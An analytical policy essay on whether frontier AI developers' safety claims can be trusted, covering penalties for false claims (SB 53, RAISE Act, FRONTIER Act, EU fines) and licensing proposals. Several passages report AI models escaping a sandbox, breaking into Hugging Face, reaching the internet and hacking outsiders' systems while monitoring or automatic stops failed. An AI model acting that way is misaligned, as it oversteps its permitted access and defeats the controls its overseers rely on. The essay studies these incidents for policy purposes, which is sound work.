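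The word "quietly" does not fit the February change well, because Anthropic (2026) announced the new policy in a public post on the day it took effect and lists the earlier versions on its website. However, the post's first paragraphs discuss reinforcing what had worked and increasing transparency, and do not mention the pause. The charge about branding is harder to dismiss. The share sale raised more than $81 billion, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86*, so a reputation for safety could be worth a great deal to Anthropic. This supports the premise that developers gain by seeming safe, but a motive to overstate does not prove that a developer's claims are false.

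Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already answered a similar list of complaints from another critic, Nathan Calvin. The sacrifices he cited included supporting SB 53, a Californian AI safety law, delaying the release of the Mythos model, and clashing with the US defence department. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) accepts that these were substantial sacrifices, though he thinks circumstances forced several of them.

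Anyone relying on developers' promises should draw a narrower lesson than either side does. Anthropic withdrew its promise openly, before anyone could show that it was obliged to pause, so the episode isn't evidence that the company lies. But any government that had counted on the pause as one of its protections lost it in a single day and had no say in the decision.

### Claims of fact that turned out to be false

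In July 2026, some of OpenAI's models escaped a sealed-off computing environment (a sandbox) during internal testing and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI tightened its controls, but on 20 September another model, which was supposed to be working offline, reached the internet through a gap in the restrictions and sent at least 20 queries to an outside chatbot.

Five days later OpenAI published an account of what had gone wrong. "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet", it wrote, as quoted in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. It had also assumed that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. The first assumption was false, and although the second was correct, detection didn't help much. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access*, a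 staff member acknowledged the alert within three minutes, but the training run failed to stop automatically as it should have, and more than two hours passed before someone stopped it by hand.

OpenAI seems to have believed its own safety case. After July it removed many of the connections through which a model might reach the internet, but kept a few for purposes such as logging. When it later had AI agents attack the remaining connections, they found weaknesses in almost all of them, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Laws that punish false statements can discourage lying, but they do much less about mistakes a company has not yet noticed.

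Anthropic also walked back a reassuring claim to Congress, according to Calvin's list of complaints. After incidents in which its Claude models hacked outsiders' systems, it had written that these were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". This claim was partly an interpretation, which makes it harder to test than OpenAI's. It also mattered more to its recipients, because legislators who blame a configuration error will write different rules from those who think the model was pursuing its own goals.

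These cases show that leading developers do make false or unsupported claims about safety, but not how often. Outsiders can count only the failures that become public, and they rarely learn that a claim was true. The hospital therefore can't use the developers' track records to calculate a replacement for its 0.7.

### How much an admission is worth

Besides admitting the September failure, OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until October, and said it would never resume training the model involved. In November it said it had held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It also conceded that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment (a model's having the aims its developers intend) to prevent harm during research, and that the Hugging Face incident showed why sandboxes alone are not enough.

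OpenAI was one of the four companies whose pause commitments the index reviewers had found weaker in July, but it paused two months later. Its written commitments were a poor guide to what it would do, and this time the public benefited from the difference.

Admissions like these are more credible than reassurance, because almost every developer will say that its safeguards work. If 95% of developers with sound safeguards say so, and 90% of those with faulty ones do too, many of them sincerely, the reassurance multiplies the odds that the safeguards are sound by only about 1.06. That would raise the hospital's probability from 0.70 to 0.71. A developer has little to gain from inventing an embarrassing failure, so when OpenAI says that its automatic stop did not work, the hospital can be almost certain that it didn't.

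That reasoning applies only when an admission hurts the company making it. In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said that frontier models had become dangerous enough to need regulation and independent testing. Experts told the Associated Press that such warnings may also win the companies political influence and appeal to investors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026). Warning that a model is dangerously powerful also advertises its power. Anthropic told investors in its share-offering documents that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #193*. He found the sentence very scary, but an investor might have read it as good news. By contrast, admitting that an automatic stop had failed would not attract investors.

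Even when a company admits something damaging, outsiders learn little about what it has left out. OpenAI's model had contacted another company's chatbot, and that company could have found the queries in its own records. A developer that expects exposure may do better to disclose the problem first. If the same automatic stop had failed during a run that never left the sandbox, outsiders would have had no record of it. OpenAI's openness about what happened in September is weak evidence that it would have reported such a case. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the company will withhold some information for a legitimate reason. OpenAI's agents have found vulnerabilities in other companies' systems, and he leaves it to those companies to disclose them.

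Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 is better evidence of candour, because it covers weaknesses that outsiders would have struggled to discover. Mowshowitz's review, *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists several. Anthropic trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and agents with access to sensitive resources once ran without monitoring or restrictions. Still, Anthropic's policy allows redactions in published risk reports, and readers cannot judge how important the redacted passages are.

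A hospital that drops a developer for reporting a failure and switches to a rival that has reported none may end up with a less safe product. If many customers do this, developers will learn to report fewer failures.

### The pledges of autumn 2026

Four days after OpenAI described its containment failure, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, according to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*. The accord is only "morally binding" and leaves the United States with self-regulation, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

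Each company promised four "layers of controls and audits". It would monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and an internal team would check that the controls work. An independent external auditor or evaluator would assess the same controls, and an independent board committee would receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

Outsiders can check parts of this, since a company can name its auditor and the members of its board committee, and a journalist can call them. OpenAI's November agreements with four outside assessors look like a step towards the third layer. The auditor judges whether the internal controls are "robust", as the accord requires, but none of the four layers obliges a company to publish the findings. A customer could therefore learn that a company has all four layers without learning that its auditor had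 reported serious faults.

The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which President Macron launched on 9 November, goes further towards publication. The signatories want a common framework for evaluating frontier models. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), developers undertake to disclose known risks and provide ways to shut models down, and non-sensitive results are to go into a public directory. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed, but Google and Meta did not (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). The French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or sanctions, and the French group CeSIA says the call lacks teeth.

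If the directory opens, relying parties and anyone else will be able to see whether a signatory's results are missing. Mistral will be an interesting case because it did not answer the index survey and, according to the Midas Project, fell short on its Seoul promise.

The promised shutdown mechanisms are much harder to check from outside. OpenAI had an automatic stop in September and could have truthfully said so in a survey that asked. It now says that a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, but an outsider such as a hospital has no way to time this.

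## Legal penalties for false or broken safety claims

The premise about incentives has a second half: too little restrains developers from overstating safety. A law that punishes false claims might restrain them without any licence. For a company weighing up a lie, the lie stops paying when

*q* × *F* > *G*

where *G* is what the company gains from the lie, *F* is what it loses if someone proves the lie, and *q* is the chance of that happening. A large fine with almost no chance of detection may deter less than a modest fine that usually follows.

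Deterrence makes the remaining claims more credible. In an earlier example, 95% of developers with sound safeguards and 90% of those with faulty ones said that their safeguards worked, so the claim barely changed a hospital's confidence. Suppose a third of the developers making the false claim know that it is false, and all of them stop making it for fear of a penalty. Then only 60% of developers with faulty safeguards make the claim, and hearing it raises the hospital's confidence from 0.70 to 0.79, compared with 0.81 under the lax licence.

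Those 60% are sincere, as OpenAI apparently was about its sandbox. For a hospital that needs 0.9, that 60% would have to fall to about 25%. The law could achieve this only if it also made sincere developers check their claims before making them.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", which have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires each of them to publish and comply with a frontier AI framework on ten topics, including how the developer sets danger thresholds, protects model weights and manages the risks of models that only its own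 staff use. A safety commitment in the framework is legally binding for as long as it stays there.

SB 53 also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers must also not misstate their compliance with their own frameworks. The ban isn't limited to official filings, so a developer could break it in a blog post or an interview.

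Statements are exempt only if they were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so even sincere companies have a reason to check their claims. Suppose OpenAI had announced in early September 2026 that its model could not reach the internet. It would probably have believed this, but a court could still have asked whether the claim was reasonable two months after other models had escaped a sandbox.

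The hospital's main concerns fall outside the ban. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping to create a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime without human oversight, or escaping control. False statements about the accuracy of chart summaries or about training on patient records would not normally be covered.

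The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that lied about catastrophic risk would break the law without facing this penalty. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, amendments to the bill cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception.

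For a company that barely counts as large, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue. If the company has a one in ten chance of being caught, the fine alone deters only lies worth less than $100,000. A company that repeated the lie might face several fines, and if a court found that it had lied, losing customers could cost it far more. But the fine is very small compared with the $81 billion that Anthropic raised in its share sale.

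The chance of detection is harder to estimate. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the law more favourably, saying that it lets companies design their own safety practices and empowers government bodies to verify what the companies say. But they also think California needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate those claims and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

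The text of SB 53 mostly supports ARI. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. But the office gets no power to inspect a company or test a model. Loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, if a catastrophe follows, or if the model deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer might therefore not have to report a failure like OpenAI's in September. The reports are also exempt from the state's public records law, so a hospital could not use that law to see them.

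Whistleblowers may be the best source of evidence. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical incidents if they report a violation or a substantial danger to the Attorney General. Companies must also keep the unredacted versions of their safety documents for five years, so investigators can compare them with a whistleblower's account.

However, the Attorney General doesn't have to wait for a whistleblower. Rob Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September as part of a formal investigation that began with the Hugging Face break-in, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). But the break-in was already public knowledge, and somebody still has to suspect a false claim before an investigation can expose it.

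### New York and the proposed federal rule

New York will add a second set of penalties on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's ban on false statements almost word for word, including the exception. It allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the original limits were $10 million and $30 million. Like California's law, the act gives misled customers no right to sue.

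New York's RAISE Act is stricter than California's law in some respects. It penalizes repeat offenders more heavily, and it requires a developer's framework to describe "in detail" how it handles each topic, whereas California requires only a description of how the company "approaches" it. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can add reporting requirements, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. But CSIS notes that the Act lacks the whistleblower protections found in most comparable schemes. It therefore does less to encourage the people most likely to reveal a false claim.

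The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would set much higher penalties for a much narrower offence. Section 4(e), in the text of July 2026, covers only the transparency report that a developer publishes when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The developer must not "knowingly" make an inaccurate statement or convey a false impression in that report. The clause excepts reasonable statements made in good faith, though it is hard to see how a statement the company knew to be inaccurate could qualify.

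| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act, section 4(e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements covered | Any about catastrophic risk or its management; also large developers' statements about following their frameworks | The same | Those in a model's transparency report |
| Sincere but careless falsehoods | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million per violation per day |
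| Who can sue | California's Attorney General | New York's Attorney General | The US Attorney General and state attorneys general who opt in |
| Status | In force | In force from January 2027 | Bill |

If a court treated each day a false report stayed online as a new violation, a year's delay in correcting it could cost a developer $365 million in penalties. Even a one in ten chance of that would outweigh a $36 million gain. But the penalty would apply only if the developer knew the statement was false, so an executive would be safer not asking awkward questions. Other clauses punish false registration details and misrepresentations in a developer's response to its outside assessors.

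The bill would also displace some state law. According to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the preemption clause targets statutes such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and leaves generally applicable laws in place. If Congress passed the July text, a false reassurance in an interview would probably no longer break any law written specifically for frontier AI, and prosecutors would have to rely on general law.

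### The European Union's fines

The European Union doesn't license general-purpose models either. Its AI Act places duties on their providers, and providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Providers can sign a voluntary Code of Practice as one way to show compliance, and those that don't sign must show the European Commission by other means that they comply. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. CSIS found that the European rules cover more models than any American state law and more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

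Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission could fine these providers from 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a provider with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. The Commission's AI Office can also demand documents and evaluate a model itself, which raises the chance of detecting violations.

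The Commission can impose this fine when a provider responds to its request for information with incorrect or misleading information. The fine does not cover a misleading sales presentation to a hospital. The hospital may never see what the provider told the Commission, so it can infer only that the provider had a strong reason to tell the Commission the truth.

### General law and the lawsuits of 2026

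Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act, which predates rules for frontier AI, bans deceptive business practices. The commission (FTC) doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive, only that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to their decision. The ban could cover the claims about accuracy and patient data that SB 53 leaves out. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company breaks it.

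States have similar laws, and several have used them against OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026, accusing the company of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety. In September it asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. On 14 October, eight more states (Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana) filed separate suits. They allege that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as safe and suitable for young people without adequately disclosing the risks. They want civil penalties and an end to the misleading claims (Mint, *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no system is perfect and pointed to its protections for younger users.

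Those nine suits mainly concern a consumer product. California's suit, which Bonta filed in mid-November, is closer to the safety claims in a frontier AI framework. It alleges that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public" by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). This is still only an allegation, but if the state wins on the claim that OpenAI misled the public, developers will have a better idea of the penalty for misleading people about how they contain their models.

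Public Citizen and three other non-profits sued in San Francisco on 12 November to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. The non-profits claim under California's unfair competition law that the companies endanger public health and interfere with property such as computer systems, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. The non-profits could win without proving that any developer had made a false safety claim.

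The non-profits cite the companies' own warnings as evidence, including the estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a one in four chance that AI's future goes very badly. Lawyers might well respond by advising other chief executives to keep such estimates private. A comment on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* raises the same worry about the ban on false statements, since a company can comply by saying nothing about catastrophic risk. SB 53 limits this by requiring large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model. But developers can still say less in interviews, and they don't have to disclose embarrassing details like those OpenAI published in September.

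Securities law probably puts the most money at stake. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought Anthropic's shares could sue if the registration statement, which includes the prospectus, contained a materially false statement or left out a material fact needed to keep it from being misleading. They would not have to prove intent, and good faith would not be a defense for the company. If a false safety claim in those documents cut the value of an $81 billion share sale by a tenth, investors would lose about $8 billion.

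Opinions get more legal protection than statements of fact. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement is not a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. The opinion can still mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about how it formed it. A company therefore takes less legal risk by saying "We believe our safeguards are adequate" than by saying "our monitoring covers every training run", but the first statement gives readers less assurance.

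Companies also have good reason to fill a prospectus with warnings, because an investor who was warned of a risk will struggle to claim that the company hid it. Anthropic's warning about dramatically accelerated progress exposed it to little legal risk. A hospital reading the same document should give more weight to any plain statement of fact that a safeguard exists, since the company could pay heavily if that statement were false. But the hospital could not recover its own losses under section 11, which compensates only investors.

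### Promises that a company can rewrite

All these penalties work best on facts that someone can check, such as whether a company ran a test. A promise to take "appropriate" measures is much harder to break. SB 53 punishes large developers for departing from their own frameworks, which also gives them a reason to write vague ones. A company that promises to pause training at a defined level of capability takes a legal risk that a competitor with a vaguer framework avoids. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues think that how much detail California demands is one of the choices that will shape the law's effect for years.

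A developer can also change its promise. In February 2026, almost two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. The law requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The developer doesn't need anyone's consent, and its justification could be that competitors have not made the same promise. The RAISE Act has the same rule, and the FRONTIER Act has a similar one.

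The FRONTIER Act would direct a new Under Secretary of Commerce to set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks. A developer could not lawfully rewrite its framework to fall below those requirements, but it could still withdraw any promise that went beyond them.

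## Proposals to license frontier developers or their models

Penalties for false claims apply only after a developer has made the claims, and a developer can escape an awkward promise by rewriting its framework. A licensing authority can intervene earlier because the developer needs its approval to go ahead. How much an outsider can learn from that approval depends on what the authority approved and whether it knew enough to judge.

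A government could license the company, each large training run or the release of each finished model. To license a company, inspectors could check whether it has competent safety staff, guards its model weights and follows its own procedures, but they would learn little about any particular model. A training licence must be granted before the model exists, so it can cover only precautions, such as how the developer seals off its computers and when it will stop to run tests. Release approval can draw on tests of the finished model, but it may come too late. It would not have prevented OpenAI's models from breaking into Hugging Face during internal testing, or stopped the model that reached the internet in September, which was in a training run.

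### Origins in 2023

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to a Senate subcommittee that a new agency license AI development above a certain level of capability and have the power to revoke licences. Days later, Microsoft published a blueprint under which a new agency would license "highly capable" foundation models. Microsoft conceded that someone would first have to define that term. Axios reported that summer that the company suggested using computing power as the measure until researchers developed a better one.

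In July, Markus Anderljung and more than 20 co-authors, some of them from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, published *Frontier AI Regulation*. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model after its release, and that models spread quickly. They recommended safety standards, registration and ways to make companies comply, which might include requiring a licence to deploy a frontier model or even to train one.

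Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, followed in September with a short framework for a law. Under it, an independent body would license developers of advanced general-purpose models on condition that they tested the models before release and reported incidents. Hawley had told Axios earlier that he did not want a system so burdensome that only major companies could comply, because that "would defeat the purpose".

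IBM called licensing "an enormous obstacle" for the many companies that build on one another's AI. It preferred to let each existing agency deal with AI in its own field, so that a health regulator, for instance, would judge medical uses. Ben Brooks of Stability AI, which develops open models, feared that a licence would let only a handful of firms continue cutting-edge research. He also said regulators needed to know what they were measuring before they thought about licences. Other critics expected open models to suffer first, because a licence probably requires someone who controls the model, and nobody controls a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

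Paul Barrett of New York University instead predicted that companies would support regulation in general but object to every specific bill. Congress passed none of these plans, so his prediction went untested. A 2024 Senate bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*, would have set up an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, but it did not become law either.

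### The proposals of 2026

Anthropic long preferred laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures and test results. Amodei explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in 2023 and 2024 the company did not know exactly what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them, so detailed rules might have missed the real risks. The hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model helped change his mind. In June 2026 he called for regulation modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which oversees the safety of American aircraft.

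Four more plans followed. In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body. In October, Representative Jayapal outlined her federal charters, and the press obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. In November, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act.

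| Proposal | What the decision covers | Who decides | If nobody decides | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's FAA-style agency | Release of a model, in light of tests for four risks | The government | Left open | Essay and policy framework |
| Hassabis's standards body | Release of a model that scores highly enough on set benchmarks | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | Release goes ahead at first, but not once a pass is compulsory | Essay |
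| Anthropic's draft bill | Release or use of a model, including use inside the company | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The model stays in use | Draft text |
| American AI Security Act | Release of a new or substantially modified model | The National Security Agency (NSA), through recommendations | Release goes ahead after the deadline | In House committees |
| Jayapal's charters | The company, every ten years, and the release of high-risk systems | Congress for companies worth $1 billion or more, a new authority for the rest | The company may not operate | Outline, not a bill |

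### Who has to prove what

Amodei wants frontier models to be regulated in a similar way to new types of airliner, which cannot carry passengers until the manufacturer shows that they are safe and the FAA certifies them. A government agency, or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects, would test the models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks.

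Anthropic (2026) published a longer policy framework alongside the essay, and it resembles aviation regulation less closely. It would require developers to engage an independent evaluator regularly, but not to wait for permission before each release. Instead, an agency would look for violations. It could act if reports were missing, if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access, or if the evaluator or the developer had found a significant risk of catastrophe. One optional safeguard would forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of the risk.

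If a model stayed on the market under these rules, an outsider could infer only that the agency had not established a violation. Evaluators would also have to publish a review of the developer's latest risk report, stating whether they disagreed with its main claims and whether the developer had good reason to black out parts of the public version. A government worried about biological weapons, for example, could learn a good deal more from that review.

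Anthropic's draft bill puts a heavier burden on the government. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, but only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators registered with the department would examine developers periodically and report any such risk within 72 hours. Developers could pay their evaluators, provided the fee did not depend on the outcome.

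This is neither a licence nor release approval, because the developer needs nobody's consent. As an invented example, suppose 70 of 100 models are safe and the court halts one in ten of the unsafe models and none of the safe ones. A model the court has not halted then has a 0.72 chance of being safe, up from 0.70. The high threshold protects developers from unjustified suspensions, but outsiders can infer almost nothing when no suspension occurs. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the bill would not let the government block a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people, or one that people were using for fraud.

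Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered that the threshold came from Californian law and that the power to halt a model needs protection against abuse. He agreed that the bar must not be so high that the government never uses the power. Mowshowitz, who includes the statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, rejects Cimino's comparison with the rules for urgent workplace and chemical hazards. He argues that those hazards are ordinary, whereas some AI failures would be irreversible, and that even for ordinary hazards the government can get a temporary court order without giving notice first. He wants the government to be able to take a model down before arguing about it. He adds that an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company.

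The law could allow both a fast order and a hearing. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, ARI's plan for federal legislation, would let designated senior officials issue an emergency order that took effect immediately and lapsed after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. To extend it, the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. A wrongly accused developer could lose a few days' sales, but that seems a small loss compared with leaving a dangerous model running while lawyers prepare a case.

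Relying parties could also lose protections under Anthropic's draft, which would override state rules on risk disclosures, outside audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. In June, Anthropic said Congress should displace state law only if it enacted a federal regime at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's framework. Cimino has since promised to revise the wording on state law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which would license auditors rather than developers.

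### Can one body judge so general a technology?

Dean Ball, who helped to write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, opposes a licensing regime like the Food and Drug Administration's for medicines. He argues in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that frontier AI poses too broad a range of risks for a single licensing body to master. He thinks the body would also face political pressure from the industry and its opponents, and would concentrate too much power over a technology that matters to the whole economy. He would rather have private organisations check what developers say about their safeguards.

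Most of the 2026 proposals deal with the first problem by covering only a few catastrophic risks. A body with a few dozen specialists in pathogens, hacking and model behaviour might manage that. But the narrower its task, the less its approval means to most customers. For questions such as whether a model gets drug doses right, IBM's 2023 suggestion makes more sense, since a health regulator already knows how to recognise a dangerous medication error.

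Covering fewer risks does less to address Ball's worry about power, because an authority that can stop a release has power over the company even if the law allows only four reasons for doing so. Anthropic's framework lists several optional safeguards against abuse, such as requiring the agency to treat equally capable models alike and giving developers a quick appeal to the courts. Equal treatment would also help relying parties, because an authority that favours its political allies will approve some unsafe models and refuse some safe ones.

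Under ARI's proposal, accredited private bodies could eventually help the government check whether a developer follows its own framework, which is a technical task. The government could never delegate judging whether the framework is good enough, because that judgement also shapes what the next set of standards should require. Both judgements matter to an outsider, because if an examiner confirmed only that a company had followed a weak framework, the company could truthfully advertise a clean result.

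### Paying for expertise

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private, industry-funded body that regulates American securities brokers under federal oversight. Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes a similar body for frontier AI, because large-scale testing requires a lot of computing power and highly paid experts. The body would test for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and check for signs of deception or attempts to bypass safety guardrails. If the dangers grew, it could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

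The body would need standards that nobody has written yet. In its commentary on OpenAI's plan for federal regulation, also from June 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, found no agreed methods for measuring loss of control, recursive self-improvement (AI systems improving themselves or their successors), or even the more familiar dangers of cyberattack and biological weapons. Brooks made much the same complaint three years earlier.

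Hassabis proposes starting with a trial in which developers would voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release. The government would make passing the tests compulsory for the American market only once they had proved effective. The testing body would update the tests perhaps every quarter. It would design the first ones in consultation with developers and later write secret ones, so that developers could not tune their models to the questions.

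During the trial, a pass would show that a developer had chosen to submit its model and that the model had done acceptably on tests developers helped design. A later pass on secret tests would be much stronger evidence. Hassabis does not say whether the body would publish its results, or who would decide that the tests were good enough to become compulsory. If the body published only passes, a missing result could mean the model had failed or its developer had never submitted it.

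Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, doubts that the voluntary stage would achieve much. He argues in an article by the South African news site TechCentral that international bodies such as the Basel committee on banking worked because non-compliance carried real penalties. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan within about a day. They may expect a lenient regulator, or they may have wanted something more predictable than the orders that had just taken Anthropic's models off the market.

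Industry funding increases the risk of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers. If five companies paid equal shares, the regulator would lose a fifth of its budget if one left during the voluntary stage. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis wants independent members to hold a majority on the board. That would help with formal decisions, but staff could still hope to work later for a company they regulate, such as Google. A compulsory levy would be a better protection, because a company that disliked the regulator's decisions could not withhold its funding.

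Capture can also happen when developers choose their own evaluators. In its framework, Anthropic acknowledges that developers may shop around for the most generous evaluator. It suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases, and that they be paid from a common fund. An evaluator whose appointment and fee don't depend on the developer has much less reason to please it. Cimino said in October that Anthropic was still thinking through how to prevent developers from shopping around.

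ARI would at first use only government staff, not examiners paid by the industry, and would assign a standing team to each developer, as the Federal Reserve does for the largest banks. It expects that the government can maintain deep expertise but probably cannot examine every developer continuously as their number grows. Private bodies would then do some of the examinations, while the government would continue to do some in every field so that it could judge the quality of their work.

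### Open and foreign models

Hassabis would apply the same tests to every frontier model, whatever its country of origin and whether or not its developer publishes the weights. He told Axios that within 18 months, open models beyond any government's control could have dangerous hacking abilities and even more dangerous biological and nuclear ones. TechCentral points out that he does not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers such as DeepSeek submit their models.

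The United States could forbid companies to offer untested Chinese models on its market. A hospital could then ask its supplier for proof that a model had passed testing. But the ban would do little to stop someone from downloading the weights to plan an attack. Licensing only American developers would leave this danger in place, though it would still address the risks from their own models, which Hassabis also expects to be serious.

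Open models also require a different test. A company that runs its model on its own servers can block dangerous requests and withdraw the model if the blocks fail. Once a company publishes the weights, users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall every copy. An authority would therefore have to assess what someone determined to misuse the model could do with it. If a model passed because of its original safeguards, a hospital could not rely on that result for a modified copy from another supplier.

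This stricter test would put some open models at a disadvantage, as their developers feared in 2023. The disadvantage seems justified for models that could help make a pathogen, because the developer cannot correct a mistake after release. It would be hard to justify for weaker models, which Hassabis would exempt.

### A review with a deadline

Gottheimer wants the government to do the testing itself. In *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, issued the day President Trump signed his executive order on frontier AI, Gottheimer (2026) complained that the order's voluntary approach "lacks real teeth". He says outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. He has a point about weapons, because a tester may need classified information to recognise which of a model's answers would help an attacker.

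Under his bill, developers would give the NSA access to a covered model and to information about its training, safety tests and planned release. The agency would examine whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline.

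A completed review would be strong evidence about those weapons, and it would mean that the developer had dealt with the problems the NSA wanted fixed. The fact that a model was on sale would be weaker evidence. In the earlier example, the strict authority's licence raised the chance that a claim was true from 0.70 to 0.95. If the NSA judged models equally well but failed to finish half its reviews in time, and developers released all the models with unfinished reviews, the chance that a model on the market was safe would fall to about 0.80, slightly worse than under the lax authority.

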